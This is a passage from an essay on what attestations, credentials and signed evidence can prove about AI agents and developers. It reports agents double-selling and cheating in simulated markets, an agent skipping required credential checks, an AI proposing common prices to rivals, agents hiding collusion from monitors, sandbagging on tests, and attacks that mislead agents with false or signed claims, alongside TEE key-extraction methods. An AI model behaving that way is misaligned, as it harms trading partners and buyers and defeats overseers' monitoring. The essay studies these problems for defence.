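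Guarding the machines is the most direct defence against an interposer, but an ordinary attestation does not show where the chip is. Sakurai proposes that the organisation guarding a machine sign the chip's unique identification number. The verifier checks the usual attestation and then confirms that the organisation has signed that chip's number. A key extracted from a chip in the attacker's possession fails this check because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to a different number. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds.

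Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud companies. According to the essay by Ritual's employee, Amazon and Microsoft already sign evidence that a machine is theirs. Google did not do this for its standard confidential machines, so a report from one of its data centres could look the same as one from a private laboratory. The essay also found that every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either began restricting who could run its machines or already did so.

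The verifier then has to trust the guards, even though many customers adopted TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. An employee could still take an interposer into the building, and one of the TEE.fail devices fits in a briefcase. Governments might also order a cloud company to attack its own machines, though Goodin notes it is unclear whether they could.

A machine's owner could also post a bond, B, and lose it if anyone proves a forgery made with that machine's key. An owner who extracts the key from their own chip would then lose money if V/q < F + B. In the last row of the table above, where verifiers catch one forgery in a thousand, the bond would have to exceed $19,000. An honest company with 1,000 chips would need to set aside $19 million, which at 5% interest costs $950,000 a year.

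The bond gives owners a reason to guard their machines, but it does not deter a thief, because the owner forfeits the money. Small firms may also be unable to afford the bond.

### Whether TEEs are fit for high stakes

Some security experts think these attacks undermine the main reason for using TEEs. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that TEEs are supposed to withstand physical access. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, told Goodin that anyone expecting private computing in an untrusted data centre should now reconsider.

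Defenders reply that a TEE can be useful without being unbreakable. A dishonest administrator who could otherwise copy a customer's data from a desk at any time may instead have to get into a guarded building and attach equipment to a running server without colleagues noticing. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who says TEEs are meant to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive and rejects the idea that they remove the need to trust the operator.

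This is a good defence of using TEEs to keep data private in a well-run data centre, where an attacker has to tamper with the particular machine that holds the data. It is much weaker for attestations from unknown machines, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and forge attestations for every verifier that accepts any genuine chip. Attestation then raises the cost of cheating to only a few thousand dollars, spread over all the forgeries.

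WhatsApp is closer to the safer case. Meta told Goodin that its extra protections would stop someone using TEE.fail from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD chips Meta uses. A blockchain network that gives its master key to any machine with a valid attestation takes a much larger risk. When asked whether a decentralised network of TEEs could be trusted with a billion dollars, the essay's author said not yet.

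An arms-control agreement would be harder still, because the government under inspection may own both the chips and the building. Gloria Z thinks it is relatively easy to extract keys through the memory connection in that setting, but that engineers can eventually prevent physical attacks. Until they do, inspectors would need to control physical access to the machines or rely on evidence that does not come from the chips.

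## What AI agents can prove to one another

Suppose Firm X's purchasing agent wants to order £100,000 of steel brackets from a supplier that the firm has never dealt with. The supplier's agent makes six claims, and the buyer's agent can check signed evidence for each of them in seconds:

| Claim | Evidence | Whom the buyer must trust | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts for a real firm | A credential based on the firm's legal entity code | The body that checked the firm's papers | That the firm is honest |
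| It has authority to sign | A grant signed by a director, and the agent's signature on a nonce | Whoever confirmed the director's role, and the director to guard the key | That the agent is doing what the director wants |
| It runs a named model with a named filter | A hardware attestation | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | What the agent's private instructions say |
| The firm meets the specification | A laboratory's signed test of a sample | The laboratory and whoever chose the sample | That the brackets in the order will match the sample |
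| The firm has low emissions | A zero-knowledge proof based on signed meter readings and invoices | The firms that installed the meters and signed the invoices | That no meter or invoice is missing |
| The firm is solvent | Signed statements from its bank and its auditor | The bank and the auditor | Debts that neither knows about, and next month's losses |

The emissions claim shows how the tools work together. In one month the supplier makes 50,000 brackets. Its electricity meter signs a reading of 100,000 kilowatt-hours, which comes to 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 0.2 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The steel maker signs an invoice for steel whose production emitted 60 tonnes, bringing the total to 80 tonnes, or 1.6 kilograms per bracket. A zero-knowledge proof can show the buyer that the figure is below 2 kilograms without revealing how much steel the supplier buys. But if the supplier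 leaves out a second meter that reads 150,000 kilowatt-hours, the proof still passes even though the true figure is 2.2 kilograms, so somebody has to visit the factory and count the meters.

Solvency is hard to prove for the same reason. Signed records are good evidence of what they list, but poor evidence that the list is complete. A bank can sign a statement that the supplier's account holds £300,000, but it may not know that the supplier borrowed £280,000 of this from someone else yesterday.

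The supplier's agent might also have sold the same week of factory time to three other customers, keeping each contract within its signing limit. AI agents do behave like this. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents traded for 30 days, then gave each of five models control of 20 of the agents for another week. All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, although nobody had told them to cheat.

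Knowing which model an agent runs is of limited use because the same model behaves differently under different instructions. When the tested agents had ordinary instructions, 15.4% of their agreed sales went through even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, this share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. An attestation that covered the model and the filter but not the instructions would have been the same in both cases.

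The director's grant also does not show that the agent is loyal to the supplier. If the buyer's agent persuades the supplier's agent to sell below cost, its signature on the contract is still valid.

### The case for deals between strangers

ARIA's programme, *Scaling Trust*, has nearly £50 million to spend on tools that let agents make deals securely. Its thesis, revised in February 2026, is that many worthwhile deals never happen because finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements costs too much, and that agents with cryptographic tools could make these steps cheap. In one example, a delivery van's agent pays residents' agents for polluting their street, a fee that could be as small as two pence and so too small to justify drafting a contract today.

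Suppose that, in the bracket order, a sound supplier would leave Firm X £20,000 better off and an unsound one would cost it £100,000. If p is the chance that the supplier is sound, the order is worth placing when 20,000p > 100,000(1 − p), so p has to exceed about 83%. If only half of unfamiliar suppliers are sound, Firm X would lose £40,000 on average by ordering from one. A £10,000 audit would show whether a supplier is sound, but the firm would need two audits on average to find a sound one, which would use up the whole gain. Credentials that cost pennies to check could make the order worth placing.

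They would have to be very reliable, though. Suppose mistakes are independent and any false claim makes the supplier unsound. If each of the six claims is true 95% of the time, all six are true only 74% of the time, and Firm X should still walk away. For Firm X to go ahead, each claim has to be true slightly more than 97% of the time.

In November 2026, CCTI announced a £2.4 million grant from ARIA. It plans to build the missing parts, which are attestations that tie data to its source and proofs that combine such attestations without disclosing them. CCTI's central hypothesis is that agents with cryptographic proofs will reach agreements that people, or agents without proofs, would not. Neither CCTI nor ARIA has shown this yet. ARIA plans to test agents in an open competition called the Arena, due to start in early 2027. It will score them on completing tasks and on keeping to their security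 rules while other teams try to make them break those rules.

In simulated markets so far, the problem seems to be bad deals rather than missed ones. Agents in *BazaarBench* traded readily without proof and often got cheated. Proofs may therefore do more good at first by stopping bad deals than by making new ones possible.

ARIA also expects to make progress on coordination even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned". This is plausible for a spending limit, which holds regardless of the agent's goals. It is less plausible for claims about a factory, because a dishonest agent can choose which records to include in the proof.

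### When the language model runs the checks

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from Technische Universität Berlin in which language models controlled the security steps. The prototype had two small organisations with two agents each. In each organisation, one agent issued a credential to the other, and the two agents that received credentials then had to check each other's over A2A. Ordinary software made and verified the signatures, but a model from OpenAI decided what to do at every step, following written instructions.

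With GPT-4.1, the check between organisations succeeded in nearly all of its ten runs. Issuing a credential worked almost every time in one organisation but often failed in the other, although the instructions were nearly identical. Some agents forgot data they had already received or waited indefinitely for a message. Others copied a credential with a field missing or a word misspelled, so its signature no longer matched. The models took up almost all of the time, while looking up keys and running the security software took less than 1%.

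Most of these failures were harmless, since a garbled credential gets rejected. But in one run, the two agents agreed that checking in one direction was enough, and the issuer handed over the credential without completing the checks its instructions required. Even one lapse in hundreds of runs is a risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If a lapse happens once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

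*AgentDID* runs its identity checks in ordinary code and adds two tests of the agent's current state. In one, the verifier sends a small task, such as summarising a text and computing its hash, to see whether the agent and its tools are working. In the other, both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results to check whether either has lost part of it. Xu and colleagues found that the whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds, both for one pair of agents and for 50 pairs at once.

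These tests are better at detecting breakdowns than fraud, because an agent could pass the small task to a more capable agent and sign the answer as its own. The design also depends on issuers being honest, which is the hardest thing to ensure in the supplier example.

### How agents respond to invented credentials

Agents also encounter unsigned claims. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents order from restaurants or hire contractors. In one experiment, some businesses added false honours to their descriptions, such as a Michelin guide mention or a James Beard award nomination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these or any of the other tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to the businesses that used them, and the small models were especially easy to fool with false honours and invented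 reviews.

Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. An honest supplier that spends 13.5 seconds proving its identity could therefore lose the order to a cheat that replies at once. To prevent this, buyers' agents would have to wait for the evidence before accepting any offer.

An AI agent can treat a valid signature as a reason to believe a false claim. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, asked an agent to choose between two software packages. The publisher of the worse one had added a false sentence to its description, stating that the rival package was no longer being developed. The agent chose the worse package in all 72 cases. When the publisher's description carried a valid signature, the agent still chose that package in 69 of 72 cases, and in half of its replies it cited the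 signature as a reason to believe the sentence. When every description was labelled as its publisher's own words, the agent repeated the label but still chose the worse package in all 72 cases.

A rule in the surrounding software did help. Under this rule, a publisher may describe its own package but has no "standing" to make claims about a competitor's. Software can check who owns which package without judging whether the claim is true. When the rule was used to decide which descriptions needed changing, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. It would not help Firm X with the supplier's claims about its own emissions, because a supplier has standing to describe itself.

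Relying on better models to make such rules unnecessary would be unwise. Louck and colleagues found that the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across eight model versions. Models also sometimes act on a claim that they recognize as forged. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) examined 509 cases in which a model carried out a requested action, and in 25 of them the same response stated that the claim behind the request was forged. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not carry out the action when they spotted a forgery.

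Checks on credentials should therefore run in ordinary code outside the model, and that code should be able to block the order. Checks of signatures, dates, revocation lists and spending limits have definite answers, so using a model for them only adds delay and the risk that someone manipulates the model into skipping them. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues used a model because credentials can contain free text that fixed rules cannot interpret, but a model can read that text after code has checked the signature. The researchers now plan to move the handling of credentials into fixed code and have the model decide only when to share them and what the claims mean.

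### Identity and payment in late 2026

The tools now in use cover only part of the supplier example. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guidance documents relevant to agent identity and judged only one, SPIFFE and related work on software identity, ready for production. SPIFFE checks where and how a program is running, then gives it a short-lived certificate. The other party learns which program is calling, but not what the program may do or on whose behalf. Companies also sell "know your agent" services, modelled on the identity checks that banks run on customers, but their credentials come in incompatible formats.

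Payments have moved faster. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates to record what a buyer approved. In the version that *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes, Firm X would approve and sign three mandates: an intent mandate to buy 10,000 brackets, a cart mandate with the supplier's price and delivery terms, and a payment mandate to release the money. The supplier checks all three before shipping. If the two firms later disagree about what Firm X ordered, the mandates are strong evidence.

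The signed mandates are weaker evidence that Firm X got what it wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) concludes that valid signatures in AP2 version 0.2 do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because someone may have manipulated the agent before the user signed. If a false statement about a rival had led the agent to choose this supplier, every mandate would still have a valid signature.

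*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in the sample software for AP2 version 0.2. Most are programming mistakes, but three come from the specification, which does not enforce fresh nonces or limits on who may receive the money. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) compares AP2 with x402, MPP and ACP, and finds that security depends on keeping the approval, the payment and the service consistent from one stage to the next. A shop that checks each message separately could accept a genuine approval for one order with a genuine payment for another.

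### Identity is not reliability

An agent can prove exactly who it is and still be bad at its job. Mittal points out that agents overstate their abilities without meaning to deceive, because they misjudge what they can do, so the problem persists even when all the agents are trying to cooperate.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate document for reliability. A profile states how much an agent does without human approval, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. In one example, a bank's agent for resolving payment problems may read records and draft messages but may not move money. The agent's credential would point to its profile, so that other systems could see what it is allowed to do. Installing a new version of the model would suspend the profile until the bank retested the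 agent.

Profiles come in three levels. At the first, the bank describes its agent from its own documents. At the second, it tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the lower two are self-assurance, and they have not yet settled who would qualify as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Until they do, a stranger who receives a signed profile gets mainly the bank's own opinion of its agent. Even an independently tested profile would show only that the agent performs as described and stays within its limits, which would not rule out a sales agent that exaggerates within those limits.

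A record of past deals could help fill this gap. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) uses an economic model to predict that lasting identities will make sellers treat buyers better when future business is valuable, and that reputation will matter more when it rests on verified transactions. But transactions are harder to verify than to record. In *BazaarBench*, buyer and seller had both confirmed the sales in which the item was missing or worse than described. Average weekly earnings per agent also rose from $20 to $33 when the agents had instructions to exploit others. In another simulated market, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that sellers planned without prompting to exploit weaknesses in the reputation system, especially in the early rounds before feedback had built up.

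### Promises that help a cartel

Tools that let a supplier bind itself to a buyer also let it bind itself to a competitor. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same bracket, which costs each of them £8 to make. Buyers need 1,000 a day and choose the cheaper firm, or buy half from each if the prices are equal. The firms' daily profits are:

| | B charges £12 | B charges £11 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges £12 | A £2,000, B £2,000 | A £0, B £3,000 |
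| A charges £11 | A £3,000, B £0 | A £1,500, B £1,500 |

A and B each earn more by charging £11, whatever the other charges. Both therefore charge £11 and earn £1,500 each, although they would earn £2,000 each if both charged £12. They could promise each other to charge £12, but no court would enforce an illegal price-fixing agreement, and each could gain £1,000 a day by breaking it. Cartels often collapse for this reason.

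Now suppose each firm's agent locks up £2,000 a day in a program that destroys the money if the firm sells below £12. Undercutting earns £3,000 − £2,000 = £1,000, which is less than the £2,000 from keeping the agreement. Matching a rival's price of £11 loses £500, which is worse than selling nothing. Both firms therefore charge £12, neither loses its deposit, and buyers pay an extra £1,000 a day.

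The agents might not need deposits. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which players commit to programs that can read each other's code. A's program could charge £12 if B's program does the same, and £11 otherwise. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that such schemes can fail when a player cannot fully inspect the other's code, or when the code can change afterwards. Hardware attestation removes much of this difficulty, because each firm could attach a fresh attestation to every price.

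ARIA warns in its thesis that agents with cryptographic skills may "collude and cartelise against humans", and it lists both hidden communication and credible commitments among the things agents can do that people cannot.

Software has already raised prices without the help of cryptography. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked. Lasting identities may push prices higher, since *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026)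 links higher prices to agents that keep the same partners. None of this evidence shows agents using cryptography to enforce a cartel, so that risk is theoretical for now.

Competition law can deal with the deposit scheme more easily than with the petrol stations. Firms that bind themselves to a common price have made an agreement, whatever software carries it out, and the signed commitments would be excellent evidence if investigators could find and read them. Firms that only watch and follow each other's prices usually break no law. *Position* (2026) argues that the law tolerates this because people find it hard to sustain, but that AI agents do not, so they should need certification before they make market decisions. Critics reply that the experiments use simplified markets, and that collusion is less likely where there are many firms or conditions change quickly. That is a good reason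 to start certification in markets with few sellers. Certification would also have to test agents against each other, since an agent that prices fairly on its own may behave differently when it meets a copy of itself.

Regulators could monitor agents' messages too, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that collusion in ordinary language is harder to detect than collusion through fixed protocols. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises developers not to train agents to avoid triggering a monitor, because they may learn to hide their collusion instead of stopping.

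Marketplaces can also limit which promises their software will enforce. A marketplace could hold deposits for promises that help buyers, such as delivering by Friday or charging no more than £12, but refuse to hold them for a promise to charge no less than £12, which mainly helps other sellers. Sellers could still make that promise elsewhere, but they would need a way to prove their prices to each other.

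Cryptography can make that proof harder to give. If a seller signs a quote with a designated-verifier signature, the signature convinces only the buyer, because the buyer could have produced it itself. A seller could then undercut the cartel without its signed quotes proving this to the other members. This does not prevent collusion among sellers who willingly run attested pricing software, and it leaves the buyer without evidence if the seller later denies the quote. The marketplace could provide that evidence by keeping an ordinary signed copy and releasing it only in a dispute.

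## What AI developers can prove to the public, to auditors and to rivals

AI developers ask for more trust than a bracket supplier does, because their products could harm people who never bought them. So far they have mostly tried to earn that trust with costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which differ in when the sender pays:

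| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Six companies' public promise to the White House to hire outside auditors |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Anthropic's 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit, for as long as the commitment lasts | Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China |
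| Reducible costs | At the start, though the sender may earn some of it back | Anthropic's strict filters against biological weapons, which probably turn away some legitimate users until the company makes them more accurate |

Governments send the same kinds of signal. CSET's examples include votes in international bodies, which tie a government's hands, and AI test centres, which are a sunk cost.

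The three Anthropic examples come from a list that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange and accepts that these steps cost Anthropic a lot. But a signal separates careful developers from careless ones only if the careless ones find it less worthwhile to send. A careless developer that wanted the US government's favour might also refuse Chinese customers. Strict biological filters are better evidence, because a careless developer would lose the same sales but care less about preventing the harm.

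Calvin's own list included Anthropic's decision to abandon its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But a binding commitment persuades people only because it gives up flexibility, so the change makes Anthropic's next such promise less persuasive.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues called on developers to make claims that outsiders could verify. Their suggestions included outside audits, secure hardware for AI processors and precise measurement of computing power. Much of this now exists. GPUs can sign attestations, and *Attestable Audits* and *Cove* showed how to test a secret model inside a TEE. Outside auditing has grown too. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risks from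 AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Methods for measuring all of a rival's computing power are still mostly at the design stage.

### Which claims a signature can support

Developers' claims vary widely in how much of them a machine can confirm:

| Claim | What signed evidence can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one customers use | The same hash in the test and in each reply | Whether the test was any good |
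| A safeguard ran | Which filter checked each reply | How much the filter misses |
| Nobody kept users' data | That only a program which deletes the data could read it | Leaks through a flaw in the chip or the program |
| Training used a certain amount of computing power | The amount used in each declared run | Runs that nobody declared |
| The model is aligned | Its scores on particular tests | How it behaves outside those tests |
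| The tests were adequate | Which tests the developer ran, and when | Which tests it should have run |
| The company will hold back under pressure | That it made the promise | Whether it will keep it |

The second claim matters because developers can be wrong about their own safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Requiring an attestation from the classifier for every reply would have exposed the gap at once if the classifier had failed to run on some messages. But the attestations would have looked normal if it had run and missed dangerous content.

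Encryption makes it manageable to prove that nobody kept a user's data, as it does for WhatsApp. Only one attested program can read the message, so the user needs to check only that program. Without encryption, someone would have to search every computer for a copy, which nobody can do. The drawback is that the developer can no longer look back over old conversations, where it might have spotted someone assembling instructions for a weapon from many harmless-looking questions.

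Claims about computing power are hard to prove. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for completing tasks, to improve safety. Chips could sign a record of how much computing each declared run used, but the record would not show whether a company had moved the rest of the training to another building.

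Developers need a way to measure alignment before they can attest to it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra concludes that the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should first produce much more evidence.

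A company that promises to hold back may later have far more to gain by breaking its promise. In September 2026 Amodei asked every leading AI company to help slow the pace of development. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei may still have asked in good faith, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, but outsiders have yet to see what Anthropic would give up.

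### Eight claims and a sceptical reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims, which attestations could support to very different degrees:

| Anthropic's claim | What an attestation could add |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities | That a particular model got a particular test score |
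| 2. Known misalignment would do little expected harm | Very little, because this is an estimate |
| 3. Severe misalignment that is present everywhere and still unknown is very unlikely | Which training process Anthropic used, at great expense |
| 4. Unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts would do little expected harm | Very little |
| 5 and 6. If a model is misaligned, safeguards will probably or fairly probably prevent a catastrophe | That monitoring and other safeguards were running |
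| 7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough | Nothing |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Who approved each change to the training code |

In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

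Attested test scores would have supported their main reason only in part, because such scores are better at proving that a model can do something than that it cannot. If a chip signs a score of 90% on a test of hacking skills, the model can hack. A signed score of 20% could mean that the model is bad at hacking, that it underperformed deliberately, or that the testers gave it poor instructions. An attestation could have shown whether Anthropic tested the right model and reported the score correctly, but not whether the model lacked the skill.

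METR's reviewers also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. How well monitoring works depends on how much activity it covers and how much misbehaviour it detects. If a monitor covers 80% of the work that AI agents do inside the company and flags 70% of the harmful actions in that work, it catches 56% of all harmful actions.

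Attestations could help verify both the monitor's coverage and its catch rate. Signed records from the monitor, compared with a full list of the agents' sessions, would show that it covered 80% of them. A TEE could also run the monitor on a secret set of staged attacks and sign the result. The public would then learn that the monitor caught 70% of the attacks without learning which attacks get past it. This test is limited by the choice of staged attacks, since a misaligned model might do something nobody thought to stage.

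This evidence would have helped the public more than it helped METR, whose reviewers had seen the withheld examples. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they too had to trust its descriptions of tests and monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions.

### Evaluators inside the company

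METR has since gained much better access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Instead, it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require some redactions.

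For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

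Anthropic could make such redactions easier to check later by publishing a salted hash of each removed passage. A court or regulator that obtained the passage could then confirm that nobody had changed it since METR's report. The public still could not judge whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions. Cotra accepts that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Signed records could reduce the need to trust evaluators' honesty, but scientists would still have to rely on their judgement unless the evidence was published.

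People who have seen the evidence sometimes still disagree about what it means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had shared extensive private data with METR, so a signature on the data would not have resolved this disagreement, though a more precisely worded threshold might have.

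*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses the social ties, and that it works in a research centre which also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's authority also weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

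The complaint about evaluators' social ties to developers matters less for evidence that anyone can check. A test score signed by a chip is just as credible if the person who started the test is friends with the developer's staff. Such friendships still matter a great deal when evaluators choose the test and decide what a low score means, which is most of what METR does.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This carries out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. They have to hire the auditors before minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. They will also choose their own auditors, which led to many false passes in Gujarat's old system.

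A law could fix the weakness Gyges describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Under such a law, a company could not end an inspection because it disliked the findings.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that companies shape rules to suit themselves. If the rules would hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic, Amodei's support for them is a weak signal of good intentions, but the law still has to be judged by what it would do.

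### An auditor in a box

A developer may refuse to let any outsider read certain data, however independent the outsider is. A proposal from 2026 called an "auditor in a box" replaces the human reader with an open-weight language model, one that anyone can download and inspect, running inside a TEE. Suppose a developer wants to search its customers' conversations for attempts to build weapons, and the customers want to be sure that it searches for nothing else:

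1. The two sides agree on a plan that lists the permitted questions, the code, the language model and the form of the answer. Both sign the plan, and neither can change it alone.
2. The customers' conversations enter the box encrypted, with a key that only the approved program holds. The developer can store the encrypted conversations but cannot read them.
3. The developer sends in a question. The program checks that the plan permits it, and the model then reads the conversations and answers.
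4. Only the agreed answer leaves the box. Ordinary code enforces this and can limit the answer to a single yes or no.

The chip's attestation shows both sides that the box is running the approved code. The developer can therefore look for dangerous patterns across many conversations, which it could not do if it deleted each one immediately.

Limiting each answer to one bit also limits how much information someone could steal by asking dishonest questions. Answering one question a week releases at most 52 bits a year, about as much as six or seven letters of text. Answering one every second could release almost 4 megabytes a year, so the plan also has to limit how often the box answers.

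The model inside the box will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags a customer, the customer can appeal by supplying more context, which the box examines under rules both sides have signed. Appeals work well for false alarms because innocent customers want to correct them. Nobody appeals when the box misses a real attack, so the developer still has to test how often that happens.

Because the model is public, a dishonest customer can also practise tricks on it in private, as a developer can with an open-source filter. The plan could list five suitable models and have the box pick one at random. A trick that works on only one of them would then succeed a fifth of the time. Each side could also add its own secret filter to detect such tricks.

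An auditor could use the same method to question a developer regularly, for example about whether it had trained on users' private data. The box can answer only from the records it receives, so a human auditor would have to return periodically to check that the box was still connected to the company's real systems. The proposal's designers have built a working demonstration, but it is not yet secure. Anyone can sign in as either party, and no determined opponent has tried to break it.

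### Perplexity as a speed limit

Amodei's proposed law includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Signed logs could show when a model finished training and when staff first used it for research. Somebody would also have to measure whether the model was much stronger.

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

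A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, if the probabilities for four tokens are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Laboratories divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison of their models would need to adjust for this, such as by measuring uncertainty per character.

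A TEE could attest to a model's perplexity on a secret text as easily as to any other test score. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other labs on the problem.

A developer could game it by making a model look much weaker without reducing its ability. Suppose the model chooses among 100,000 tokens. The developer halves every probability and spreads the other half of the total probability evenly over all the tokens, which adds only 0.000005 to each. The four probabilities in the example become almost exactly 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/8, and the perplexity rises from 4 to almost 8. The tokens' ranking stays the same, so a program that always picks the most likely token writes the same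 text as before.

An inspector who could read the software would catch this version of the trick. Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer because it involves no cheating. A limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. The limit could therefore encourage a kind of training that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently slowed down for safety reasons.

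Kaplan has the better argument if perplexity is the only limit. Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several, especially if evaluators also test what a model can do with tools. Those tests would have a similar problem, though, because a developer trying to stay below a limit wants a low score, and attestations support low scores least well.

### What a rival has not declared

A record's completeness is harder to check than its accuracy. Inspectors can open an entry and compare it with other evidence, but they can't do this for readings that were never entered, such as those from the bracket supplier's undeclared meter.

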